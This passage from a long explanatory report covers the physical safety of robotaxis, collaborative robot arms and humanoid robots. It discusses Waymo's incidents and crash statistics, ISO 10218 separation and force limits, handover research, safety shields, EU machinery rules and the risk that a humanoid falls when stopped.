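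The DMV's ban on Waymo's cars using freeways has no end date. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV could ban Waymo from freeways alone because its April rules let it restrict where a fleet operates, instead of suspending the whole driverless service as it did with Cruise.

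The lack of injuries is only weakly reassuring. Road workers rely on cones and closed lanes to keep traffic away, and a car that enters the closed area at speed removes that protection even if it hits no one.

### The collision with a child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a girl outside her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run across the street between it and the car in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph, according to the NTSB. It braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

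Waymo said its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed the car to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo used its own model of human reactions, which it describes as peer-reviewed, to estimate that a fully attentive driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

The comparison depends on reaction time. If both drivers brake hard at 7 m/s², braking about 0.3 seconds earlier accounts for the difference between 6 and 14 mph. A computer with a clear view can plausibly react that much sooner.

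But Waymo's model assumes that a human driver would have approached at the same speed as its car, even though children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars were nearby. By a rough calculation, a car that began braking at the same point as Waymo's would have stopped short of the girl from just under 16 mph, and a human who braked as late as the model assumes would have done so from a little under 10 mph. So a cautious driver who had slowed to a crawl outside a school might have avoided the collision, despite slower reactions.

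NHTSA is therefore examining whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, and what it did after the impact. The NTSB is also investigating and has so far published only preliminary findings.

The aftermath was better than that of the Cruise crash, in which the taxi drove off with a pedestrian underneath it. The Waymo car stayed in its lane while a remote agent called the emergency services, and it moved to the kerb only when the agent later directed it there. However, Waymo told Markey in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from an agent. Cruise's taxi had also moved without waiting for its remote staff.

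### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

One collision can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, so the company compares crash rates across its fleet. In its letter to Markey, Waymo reported 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse over its first 127 million driverless miles than for human drivers in the same areas. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. A company spokesperson had earlier claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

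These are Waymo's own figures, but they are better evidence than most claims in this field. The miles are driverless, so there was no human driver to prevent crashes, as there is in Tesla's supervised system. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

Serious crashes are rare, so the percentages are less exact than they look. As an invented example, suppose Waymo's cars had 3 serious crashes and human drivers would have had 30 over the same distance. That is a 90% reduction, but with so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 98%. Counts like these would establish a large benefit, but they couldn't reliably distinguish a 90% reduction from a 95% one.

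Waymo's apparent safety advantage also depends on which human drivers it is compared with. The average driver's record includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, often in old cars. That average is a fair benchmark for estimating how a city's injuries would change if robotaxis replaced typical driving, but it overstates the benefit if they mostly replace sober taxi drivers in new cars with automatic emergency braking. Underreporting biases the comparison against Waymo, because many minor human crashes never reach the police, while Waymo has to report its own.

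Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion about whether Waymo's death rate is below the national average. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, in roughly 3.3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average only 1.5 deaths over 127 million miles, and would have none about a fifth of the time. Waymo would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was below the national average, or about 400 million miles with one death. City streets tend to have fewer deaths per mile than rural roads, so a fair test would need even more miles.

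The overall crash rate is also weak evidence about freeway safety, because Waymo has offered freeway rides only since late 2025. It excludes failures that did not end in a crash, including the delayed ambulance, the school buses and the closed lanes on Route 101. A fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still break particular rules in ways that a regulator should not accept.

Tesla's driverless taxis do not yet provide a useful comparison. The company has filed 43 crash reports for them, with a median speed of 1 mph. Crashes at that speed rarely injure anyone, so they are not comparable to the injury crashes in Waymo's figures.

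## Robot arms beside workers: separation, contact limits and passing objects

A robot arm that hands parts to a factory worker has to come within touching distance many times an hour, whereas a driverless taxi should never touch a pedestrian. For example, an arm might pick metal brackets from a tray and hold each one out to the worker who will fit it, with no fence between them. The worker is busy with their own job and isn't supervising the arm.

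The main rules for robot arms working beside people are in ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. A new edition came out in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Part 1 is for robot makers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that install robots in workplaces. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the 2011 and 2025 editions and found that the new edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a separate 2016 specification for people and robots sharing a workspace.

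The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task. An arm with soft, rounded links can still cut someone if it holds a bracket with sharp corners. The standard covers only industrial settings, so it would not apply to an arm that hands a cup to a hospital patient.

ISO 10218 offers two main protections for people working beside a robot arm. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the arm far enough away to stop before it touches anyone. Power and force limiting allows contact but limits its force.

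### Keeping a safe distance

The protective distance is the gap at which the arm must start to stop:

*protective distance = person's travel + robot's travel before it reacts + robot's stopping distance + allowances*

The calculation includes the distance the person travels during the arm's reaction and braking times, since the person may keep walking until the arm stops. The allowances cover how far a hand can reach past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. The 2025 edition made this calculation binding.

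*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses typical values of 1.6 m/s for a person's walking speed, 0.15 seconds for reaction time, 2.5 m/s² for braking and 0.25 metres for the total allowance. At that braking rate, an arm moving towards the worker at 1.0 m/s would take 0.4 seconds to brake.

| Component | Calculation | Distance |
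|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.4) | 0.88 m |
| Robot's travel before it reacts | 1.0 × 0.15 | 0.15 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 1.0² ÷ (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 m |
| Allowances | | 0.25 m |
| Total | | 1.48 m |

More than half of the total comes from assuming that the worker might walk straight at the arm, although the worker is usually standing still. A slower arm can come closer. With the same values, the arm may move at 0.56 m/s when the worker is 1 metre away and 0.31 m/s at 0.75 metres, and it must be stationary at 0.49 metres.

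Slow perception increases the distance needed between the worker and the arm. If the arm's neural network needs an extra 0.3 seconds to process the camera images and confirm that someone is there, the worker can travel 0.48 metres and the arm 0.30 metres in that time. This adds 0.78 metres to the protective distance, bringing it to 2.26 metres. The arm would also have to be stationary whenever the worker was within 0.97 metres, which is further than most people can reach.

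Even without that delay, the rule can bring work almost to a halt. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm doing pick-and-place work for 15,000 seconds (just over four hours) near a person whose movements came from recordings. Under conventional separation monitoring, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps. With a controller that predicted the smallest gap between the arm and the person during braking, and could steer the arm off its path, it completed 994 laps. However, the arm strayed far from the path, and in a real workshop it might have hit a fixture or confused the worker. A version of the controller that could also slow the arm and had to keep it near the path cut the average deviation by 63%.

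### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting depends on which part of the body the arm might hit and whether that part can move away. If the arm hits a hand that can recoil, the force peaks briefly and then falls, but if it traps the hand against the bench, the pressure continues until the arm backs off. The standard sets separate limits for these two kinds of contact in each of 29 body regions.

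The contact limits are based mainly on pain. ISO/TS 15066 drew on a University of Mainz study that pressed a blunt instrument against 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. The new edition kept the 2016 values. These values are in an informative annex, but Hartmann and colleagues regard them as essential in practice because the binding text refers to them. Integrators must now also measure the forces and pressures of possible contacts.

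To turn a force limit into a speed limit, treat the body part as a spring. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) lists the quantities involved:

- *F* is the force limit for the body part.
- *k* is its stiffness.
- *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, meaning the mass that each brings to the collision.

The two masses combine into a reduced mass μ, where 1/μ = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ. At the moment of greatest compression, all the energy of their relative motion is in the spring:

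*½μv² = F² ÷ 2k*, and therefore *v = F ÷ √(μk)*

For the hand, the standard gives an energy limit of 0.49 joules, an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 N/m. The force limit is *F* = √(2*kT*), where *k* is the stiffness and *T* is the energy limit, or about 271 newtons. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) calculates an effective mass of 4.26 kg for its robot arm at the point of contact. The reduced mass of the hand and arm is then 0.526 kg, and the permitted speed is 271 ÷ √(0.526 × 75,000), or about 1.4 m/s.

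The limit applies to the arm's speed relative to the hand, so if the worker reaches for the bracket at 1 m/s, the arm may approach at only about 0.4 m/s.

The limit also drops sharply if the hand is trapped, because the hand cannot recoil and the arm's whole effective mass counts. The table applies energy limits listed by Thumm and colleagues to the same arm.

| Contact | Energy limit | Permitted speed |
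|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface, free hand | 0.49 J | 1.4 m/s |
| Blunt surface, trapped hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Blunt surface, trapped face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Sharp edge, trapped hand | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

The limit for a sharp edge comes from injury research, not from the standard. Thumm and colleagues consider the standard's limits too high to prevent skin damage from sharp objects. They also criticise a simpler option in the final draft of the new edition, which is to treat any contact as safe if the arm moves at less than 0.25 m/s. At that speed their arm has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy. This is well within the limit for a trapped hand and a blunt surface, but slightly above the limit for a trapped face and more than six times the limit for a sharp edge.

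The first peak of force in a collision is over before a robot arm can sense the contact and react, so the arm has to be moving slowly enough beforehand to keep that peak within safe limits. A quick reaction still helps to release a trapped hand.

### When the distance has to reach zero

An arm that must stop 0.49 metres from the worker cannot put a bracket into their hand. It can hold the bracket out and wait for the worker to take it, or it can switch to power and force limiting for the last part of the movement. With the values above, an arm limited to 0.48 m/s in case it traps a hand could switch at about 0.9 metres from the worker, where both rules allow the same speed. That speed would suit a blunt part that the arm presents at waist height. A sharp bracket would require a much lower speed or a gripper that covers the edges.

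Passing an object has four stages, and different errors can occur in each.

| Stage | What the robot has to judge | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Whether the worker wants the part and where their hand will be | It misreads a reach for a screwdriver as a reach for the part |
| Shared grip | Whether the worker has hold of the part, and where their fingers are | It grips or moves close to the fingers |
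| Load transfer | Whether the worker is supporting the weight | It mistakes a touch for a firm grasp |
| Release | When to open the gripper | It drops the part, or makes the worker pull |

Simple rules for when a robot should let go of an object work poorly. *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (Li, Shao and Hsu, 2026) tested two such rules with 12 people and 30 rigid objects. Under the first, the robot released the object when the force on it changed by more than 1 newton. The robot often let go at the first touch, and 67.5% of hand-overs succeeded. Under the second, the robot waited until the person had taken 80% of the object's weight or, if the object was very light, pulled up with at least half a newton. This rule succeeded in 65% of hand-overs, and the failures occurred because the robot dropped light objects early and did not release some heavy ones.

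Li and colleagues' own method makes the arm test the person's grip. When the arm senses contact, it moves the gripper up and down by up to 2 centimetres and measures the resistance. A hand resting under the object resists only downward movement, but a firm grasp resists movement in both directions. The robot fits a simple statistical model to these measurements and lets go when the model indicates with 99% confidence that the person can support half the object's weight and push back in both directions. The method worked in 117 of 120 hand-overs (97.5%).

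The participants wore blindfolds so that they could not make up for the robot's mistakes, and a sighted worker would probably drop fewer parts with any of the methods. The more reliable robot scored 63.5 out of 100 for usability, against 67.9 for the one that let go at a touch. One participant complained that the more reliable robot took too long to check. Factories that need to work quickly might therefore choose the faster rule despite its lower reliability.

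Marra, Berti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Tactile Encoding and Compliance for Intent-Aware Robot-to-Human Bimanual Handover*, trained a robot to determine when to let go of an object. They adapted a vision-language-action model using demonstrations in which a remote operator moved a humanoid's arms to pass a box to eight people. The operator released the box about one second after each person said they were really pulling. The trained policy used camera images, joint positions and the last 0.9 seconds of fingertip force. A separate controller made the arms yield when someone pulled.

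Ten new participants then tried three versions, with 100 trials of each. In half of the trials the robot was supposed to release the box, and in the other half it had to hold on despite touches, taps or pulls in the wrong direction.

| Version | Correct outcome | Median delay before release |
|---|---|---|
| Touch and yielding arms | 93% | 1.70 s |
| Touch, without yielding arms | 82% | 2.00 s |
| Yielding arms, without touch | 54% | 2.35 s |

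Without touch sensing, the robot correctly held on in only 10% of trials in which a person gripped the box but didn't pull, probably because its arms yielded slightly to the person's hands and the policy treated this movement as a pull. On ten recorded episodes full of shakes and taps, a policy that used only the current force crossed the threshold for opening the robot's hands 51 times, compared with 3 times for a policy that also used the forces from the previous second.

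The best version still made the wrong choice in 4 out of 10 trials with short, sharp pulls, which can be as strong as a real pull. Marra and colleagues tested only a cardboard box and left other objects and grips for future work. Errors would matter more with a heavy casting.

How the robot presents an object also affects safety, since a worker who has to turn a tool round in their hand may touch the blade. Scheidemann, Tulbure and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection*, used an image generator to produce pictures of hands using the tool in different ways. The robot picks the picture closest to the person's actual hand and turns the tool to suit it. In a study with 12 people, 2.67 times as many hand-overs needed no adjustment as with an earlier method, and ten participants thought the robot understood the task better. Their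 ratings of safety and comfort did not differ significantly between the methods. The robot chooses the grip before the hand-over starts and then follows the hand as it moves, but it does not change the grip if the worker decides to hold the tool differently.

Gripping close to fingers is a particular danger when the worker passes a part back to the robot. *Toward Human-Robot Teaming* describes a 2025 policy that learned in simulated scenes to take objects from a person's hand. The policy uses image masks that mark which pixels belong to the hand and which to the object. At each step, it predicts a small movement and the probability that it should close the gripper. In tests, the robot kept away from the hand with both familiar and new objects. But if a mask labels a gloved finger as part of the object, the gripper may close on the finger. Limiting the gripper's force would protect the finger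 even then.

### A safety shield around a learned planner

A learned planner can propose a dangerous movement at any time, and nobody can test it in every situation. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, get around this by not trusting the planner at all. They put it behind a safety shield, which lets the arm carry out a proposed movement only if a verified stop will remain available afterwards. The shield works as follows:

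1. About five times a second, the learned planner proposes a position for the arm to move to.
2. Conventional software works out a path to it. The shield takes the next 4 milliseconds of that path and adds a braking manoeuvre that ends in a complete stop.
3. It calculates everywhere the arm could be before it has stopped, and everywhere the person could be if they moved in any direction at up to 2 m/s.
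4. If these regions do not overlap, the arm takes the step. If they do, it carries out the braking manoeuvre that the shield verified one step earlier.

The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and takes a step only if the shield has verified a way to stop at the end of it. The arm therefore always has a verified way to stop, whatever the planner proposes. The shield runs 250 checks a second, each taking about half a millisecond.

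Thumm and Althoff trained a planner by trial and error in simulation, beside a simulated person whose movements came from motion-capture recordings. With random targets, the planner had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes without a safety shield and in none with it. Both versions ended up reaching about 65% of their targets. With the shield, another 10% of episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, which the shield cannot prevent. The rest ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way.

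In a harder task, the person blocked the shortest route. The planner learned to go around the person only with the shield, probably because collisions no longer ended its attempts early. Without the shield, it still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training.

The simulation satisfied the shield's assumptions by design, so the absence of dangerous collisions shows only that the software does what the proof requires. How much the shield slows the arm down is more informative, and Thumm and colleagues measured this in their later work. They recorded six people doing five jobs, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and replayed the recordings beside a simulated arm.

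| Rule for the arm | Share of its unrestricted motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of its base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Shield that stops the arm before any contact | 59.2% |
| Shield that allows low-energy contact | 92.6% |

The last row shows the new version, SARA shield, which works out whether a possible contact could trap the person, then checks that the arm's energy would be below the limit for that body part. Distinguishing trapped from free contact raised the figure from 82.3% to 92.6%. A real arm completed 93.7% of its motion with this shield and 55.9% with the one that avoids all contact. The new version also suits the bracket example, unlike the older shield, which would never let a moving arm touch the worker's hand.

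These guarantees hold only if the arm knows the person's position within a fixed error and delay, and the worker does not strike the arm. They also assume a maximum speed for people, which the 2022 shield set at 2 m/s and the 2024 version at 1.6 m/s, although both took their figure from the same standard. Over the 0.55 seconds in the earlier example, a person moving at the higher speed would travel 22 centimetres farther, and a quick grab may well exceed either speed. The energy limits for sharp tools also assume that human skin behaves like the skin of an animal's dew claw.

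A shield based on stopping is less useful for a walking robot, which may fall over if it stops suddenly. It also doesn't make the planner better at the task, so an arm can move safely and still drop the brackets it handles.

### Why learned person detection is hard to certify

A shield removes the need for a reliable planner, but it still depends on a reliable system for locating the person. Thumm and colleagues used motion tracking in a laboratory. A factory would more likely use cameras and a neural network, and if the network misses a hand, the shield will allow a path straight through it.

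Safety engineers normally certify a protective function by tracing each requirement to a part of the design, reviewing that part, and calculating how often the hardware will fail. But a neural network has no particular line of code that recognises a gloved hand, and it can fail even when the hardware is working.

Testing alone can't establish that the network is reliable enough. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required safety functions to reach "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours. Engineers would need about three million hours of testing without a dangerous miss, or 340 years on one machine, to show with 95% confidence that the network's own errors are that rare. The result would also apply only to the clothing, lighting and postures in the test.

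ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, divides AI components into three classes. Engineers can apply existing safety standards in full to Class I. The standards don't fully cover Class II, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and add other measures to fill the gaps. For Class III, nobody knows a sufficient set of measures. A deep network that finds people in camera images would probably be Class II at best. The report is guidance and does not certify anything. It also covers how an AI component is used. A learned planner behind an independent shield is much easier to accept than a learned detector that the shield relies on.

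The usual solution is to assign the safety function to a simpler sensor. A certified laser scanner or radar can stop the arm when anything enters a zone, without recognising it as a person. Parma and colleagues combined a camera that tracks 18 points on the body with a radar-based sensor that checks the person's position. They note that certified systems for tracking people have started to reach the market, so the difficulty may be temporary.

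A simple scanner that detects only that something is 0.8 metres away, however, cannot distinguish a hand from a face, so the arm has to observe the strictest limit. Much of the speed that SARA shield gained came from locating each part of the body. Learned detectors are therefore most valuable for this task, which is also the one for which they are hardest to certify.

*Rethinking robotic safety* (Sharif, 2026) argues that current standards assume predictable, pre-programmed movements and no longer suit robots that learn. Sharif wants safety zones that change in real time, enforced by a predictable core that works even if the AI fails. His company, 3Laws, has an interest in that approach, and his criticism is a little unfair because the separation formula in ISO 10218 already allows the distance to vary with speed. But his proposed split between the AI and a predictable core is close to the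 one in Thumm and Althoff's shield.

### What European law will require

The EU Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive with no transition period. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) explains that most makers of high-risk machines can avoid an outside assessment by fully applying the recognised standards. But if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an independent assessor, known as a notified body, must examine the product. The machine must also stay within defined safety limits however its behaviour develops.

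Gowling WLG, a law firm, takes this to cover any machinery that uses machine learning for a safety function, but the wording allows a narrower reading. If the network that detects the worker was trained at the factory and has not changed since, its maker could argue that it no longer evolves. A cautious maker would plan for the outside assessment anyway, because a fixed network can miss a hand just as easily as one that is still learning.

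The EU's AI Act was going to add its own requirements for machinery, such as rules on the quality of training data. In 2026 the EU removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems, to avoid regulating the same product twice. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that machines will have to meet only the rules for their own sector, which must provide equivalent protection. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new start date for the obligations on high-risk AI built into products.

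Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that the Machinery Regulation does not yet provide equivalent protection. The regulation has nothing comparable on data quality, and the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI requirements to it. The opinion piece gives little weight to the outside assessment that starts in January, but an assessor has less to check a detector against when there are no detailed legal requirements for training data.

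The amended Act also narrows the term "safety component". A feature that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts automatically as high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone. If the new machinery rules do the same, the planner that chooses how to present the bracket might not have to meet the strictest requirements, as long as an independent shield controls the arm. The network that locates the worker's hands for the shield would still have to meet those requirements.

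## Humanoid robots: why an emergency stop can itself injure

An emergency stop that cuts power to a two-legged robot can endanger anyone nearby, because the robot falls over. According to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, the fall may be more dangerous than whatever made the stop necessary. Cutting the power and applying the brakes usually makes a fixed robot arm safe, because the arm is bolted to its stand.

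### Balance that depends on power

Engineers call this kind of balance actively controlled stability. The draft ISO standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* applies the term to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The category also includes some four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels.

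An object stands by itself only while its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by its points of contact with the floor. A humanoid's feet enclose a much smaller area than a table's legs do, and that area shrinks to a single footprint during each step. Sensors measure how far the robot is leaning, and a computer adjusts the joint motors many times a second to correct the lean. In a brisk walk, the centre of mass regularly moves beyond the supporting foot, and the robot has to take the next step to avoid falling. If an emergency stop freezes the robot at that moment, it topples.

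*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) therefore advises engineers to assume that a humanoid is unstable even with every joint locked. The report presents the findings of a study group of more than 60 people at the IEEE, an engineers' association.

### How hard and how far a humanoid can fall

The energy available in a fall is the robot's mass times gravity times the height of its centre of mass. For a 70 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres:

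*70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules*

A 70 kg person running at 15 km/h has about the same energy. The example is close to a typical humanoid, since Prather and Keller report that current models average 66 kg and 163 cm.

Only part of that energy would reach a person, because the robot's joints and the floor would absorb some of it and a standing person would be hit before the robot had fallen all the way. But even 1% of it, about 6 joules, is 12 times the 0.49 joules that the industrial robot standard allows for a blunt contact with a free hand. That limit is based on pain, so exceeding it does not necessarily mean serious injury. Prather and Keller write that nobody yet knows what contact limits would suit a humanoid.

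By a rough calculation, if the robot topples like a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s. A fall from a 5-degree lean takes about 1.2 seconds, so a bystander who needs a second to react has about 0.2 seconds left to step away.

One danger zone Prather and Keller suggest is a circle whose radius equals the robot's height, stretched in the direction the robot is moving. For a stationary robot 1.7 metres tall, the circle covers about 9 square metres. An outstretched arm or a long load would extend the zone.

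The clear space has to be larger still if people may be walking towards the robot. At 1.6 m/s, the walking speed used in the earlier robot arm example, a person covers 1.9 metres during the fall. They would have to be at least 3.6 metres away when the fall began, compared with 1.48 metres for the arm.

### Safer ways to stop

A humanoid has several alternatives to simply collapsing, but most of them depend on parts that a fault may have disabled.

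| Response | What has to keep working | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Nothing | The robot falls immediately, in any direction |
| Lock the joints | Brakes | It topples if it was off balance |
| Curl up | Joint motors, controller and some power | It may still fall, but over a smaller area |
| Sit or kneel | Leg motors, balance sensors, controller and a few seconds of power | It may come down on someone close by |
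| Stop the arms and stay standing | Leg motors, balance sensors, controller and continuous power | A shove or a second fault can still bring it down |
| Keep people out of the fall zone | Fences, or sensors separate from the robot | Anyone who gets inside is unprotected |

Suppose a worker presses the emergency stop because the robot's arm is swinging wildly. If the legs are working normally, the robot can sit down and then switch off its motors. To sit down, it needs reserve power if its battery has disconnected, and a second controller if its main computer has frozen. Level 3 cars have backup brakes and steering for a similar reason. Even with both backups, a broken knee motor could prevent the robot from sitting.

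Stopping only the arms is also difficult. A walking robot has to finish its step first, and its arms may be helping it balance. If a single learned policy moves the whole body, engineers cannot switch off its arm commands and assume the legs will keep the robot upright.

Prather and Keller propose an example scale for how robots respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. At level 0, the robot just loses power. At level 3, it senses its surroundings and moves to a safe state. At level 4, it always keeps a posture in which a sudden failure would not endanger anyone, for instance by leaning so that it would fall away from a nearby person. This approach doesn't require anything to work after the failure, but the robot must have located everyone correctly beforehand, and there may be no safe direction to fall if people are on both sides of it.

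Balance is therefore part of the safety system, which makes it hard to certify. The usual rating, based on hardware failures per hour, excludes falls in which nothing broke, such as those caused by a slippery floor or too strong a push. Prather and Keller recommend measuring how often the robot keeps its balance in particular conditions, and they cite ISO 21448, a standard for cars, as a model.

### Learned movements near people

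Engineers increasingly train a humanoid's whole-body control in simulation, with rewards for staying upright and completing a movement. The robot may then take a quick step or fling out an arm to recover from a shove. Engineers did not script these reactions, so they cannot look up in the code how far the arm will swing.

A simple model shows how much room a recovery step can take. It treats the robot as a weight on top of a light leg. To come to rest, the robot must put its foot at what engineers call the capture point:

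*distance to the capture point = speed × √(height of centre of mass ÷ gravity)*

A robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres high, shoved so that it moves at 0.5 m/s, would need to take a 15 cm step to keep its balance if its foot could land instantly. The robot keeps tipping while its leg swings, so if the foot takes 0.3 seconds to land, the step has to be about 40 cm. A shove twice as strong doubles both distances. Training that rewards only balance does nothing to discourage the robot from stepping on someone's foot or hitting them with an elbow.

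Most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards, but Prather and Keller note that a humanoid's movements to recover its balance can create one. Prohibiting these movements would not solve the problem, because the robot might then fall on someone instead. The robot's control policy has to weigh the two dangers, which requires information about where people are.

The IEEE group suggests testing robots with shoves, slopes, uneven floors and loads, but these can be combined in far more ways than anyone could test. Nobody has shown that a robot that passes such tests will be stable in real work. Prather and Keller add that learned policies and other complex controllers make the risk of a fall harder to understand.

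A humanoid's appearance may also lead people to stand closer than is safe. The study group received 50 responses when it surveyed experts and laypeople. The most common view about appearance was that a human-like body leads people to overestimate what a robot can do and sense, and how safe it is to stand beside. This is plausible, because a robot that turns its head towards someone appears to be paying attention to them even if its software has not detected them. However, the survey collected opinions and did not measure how close people stand.

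### Two kicks and a lawsuit

On 7 September 2026, a humanoid robot in Shaoxing, China, kicked a remote control out of its operator's hand. *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (adn Noticias, 2026) reports that the operator had started the robot's program a few seconds earlier. He dodged another kick, picked up the remote control and moved away. The robot finished with something like a martial arts bow. Khaama Press reports no injuries.

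The cause is disputed. Khaama Press reports that neither the developers nor the authorities had announced one. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), from a Russian state broadcaster, says the developers blamed either a failure in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor. The bow suggests a third possibility, that the robot was performing a planned martial arts routine and the operator was standing too close. adn Noticias points out that the video does not show that the robot intended to attack anyone.

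The reports do not establish whether the controller included the robot's emergency stop. If it did, the kick briefly left the operator without a way to stop the robot, which is a good reason to give a second stop device to someone standing outside the robot's reach.

Three months earlier, a humanoid had kicked a small child at a public demonstration. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended", while witnesses remembered the event differently. The engineers' explanation is not reassuring, because a self-test would find no fault in a robot that correctly performs its planned kick while a child is within reach. Either the robot or its operators should have kept that space clear.

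The lawsuit concerns Figure AI, an American humanoid developer. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 after he warned executives that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, reports his claim that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. Gruendel also says that the safety plan he presented to investors was "gutted" the same month a large funding round closed.

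Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false. The case concerns both the strength of a moving robot and how the company treated safety work, so better balance would not resolve the concerns it raises. A damaged door would be evidence of a dangerous malfunction, but it would not show how much force the robot would exert on a person's head.

### Humanoids in factories

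Full separation is the simplest interim solution. If everyone is outside a fence that encloses the whole fall zone, an emergency stop can cut the power and let the robot drop. The fence doesn't protect someone who has to go in to clear a jam, but a gate that unlocks only after the robot has sat down would. So would an overhead gantry that holds the robot up, which Prather and Keller mention as an option for hazardous areas.

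Separating humanoids from people also removes much of the reason for buying them, which is that they can work in spaces built for people. Mobile warehouse robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact and stopping when someone gets too close, as Melonee Wise, a roboticist quoted by Tech Briefs, points out, but a humanoid has to touch things to be useful.

City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a factory where ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, uses 15 Kuavo humanoids to load and move parts at 15 workstations. Each loading cycle takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. The article lists people moving around as one of the disturbances the robots had to learn to handle, so the workshop is probably not completely closed off. The article does not mention fences, scanners or marked zones, and it is unclear how the factory protects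 those people.

ZhaoFeng is also considering having the robots calibrate their positions outside operating hours to gain two to three hours of production a day. Fewer people would then be nearby during calibration.

The robots have run for about 1,000 hours in a year and handled more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. At 35 to 40 seconds each, 60,000 parts take about 580 to 670 hours, so the 1,000 hours must be the total for all 15 robots. That is very little experience for judging rare accidents. Even if no robot had fallen in that time, the true rate could be as high as one fall every 330 hours, at 95% confidence. The success rate covers only how well the robots handle parts, so it doesn't show whether they are safe to stand beside.

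### Rules for robots that can fall

Most existing robot safety standards cover machines that are fixed in place or stable without power. ISO is writing a new one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that rely on active control to stay stable. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, when national members comment on the text. It still needs a wider vote and final approval.

ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to the German standards body DIN's project page, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. The EU Machinery Regulation takes effect in January 2027, so manufacturers selling in the EU will probably have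 to comply with it for more than a year before the dedicated standard is ready.

The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not have applied to the robot that kicked the child. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A planned second part will cover how companies install these robots for particular jobs, which matters because the size of a safe fall zone depends on the workplace as well as the robot.

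Published views differ on how specific the rules should be. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, favours defining safety outcomes and letting manufacturers decide how to achieve them. Prather and Keller want measurable thresholds for stability, because a tester cannot check a general requirement to operate safely near people. A standard can satisfy both if it sets a threshold, such as how strong a push the robot must withstand, without prescribing the controller.

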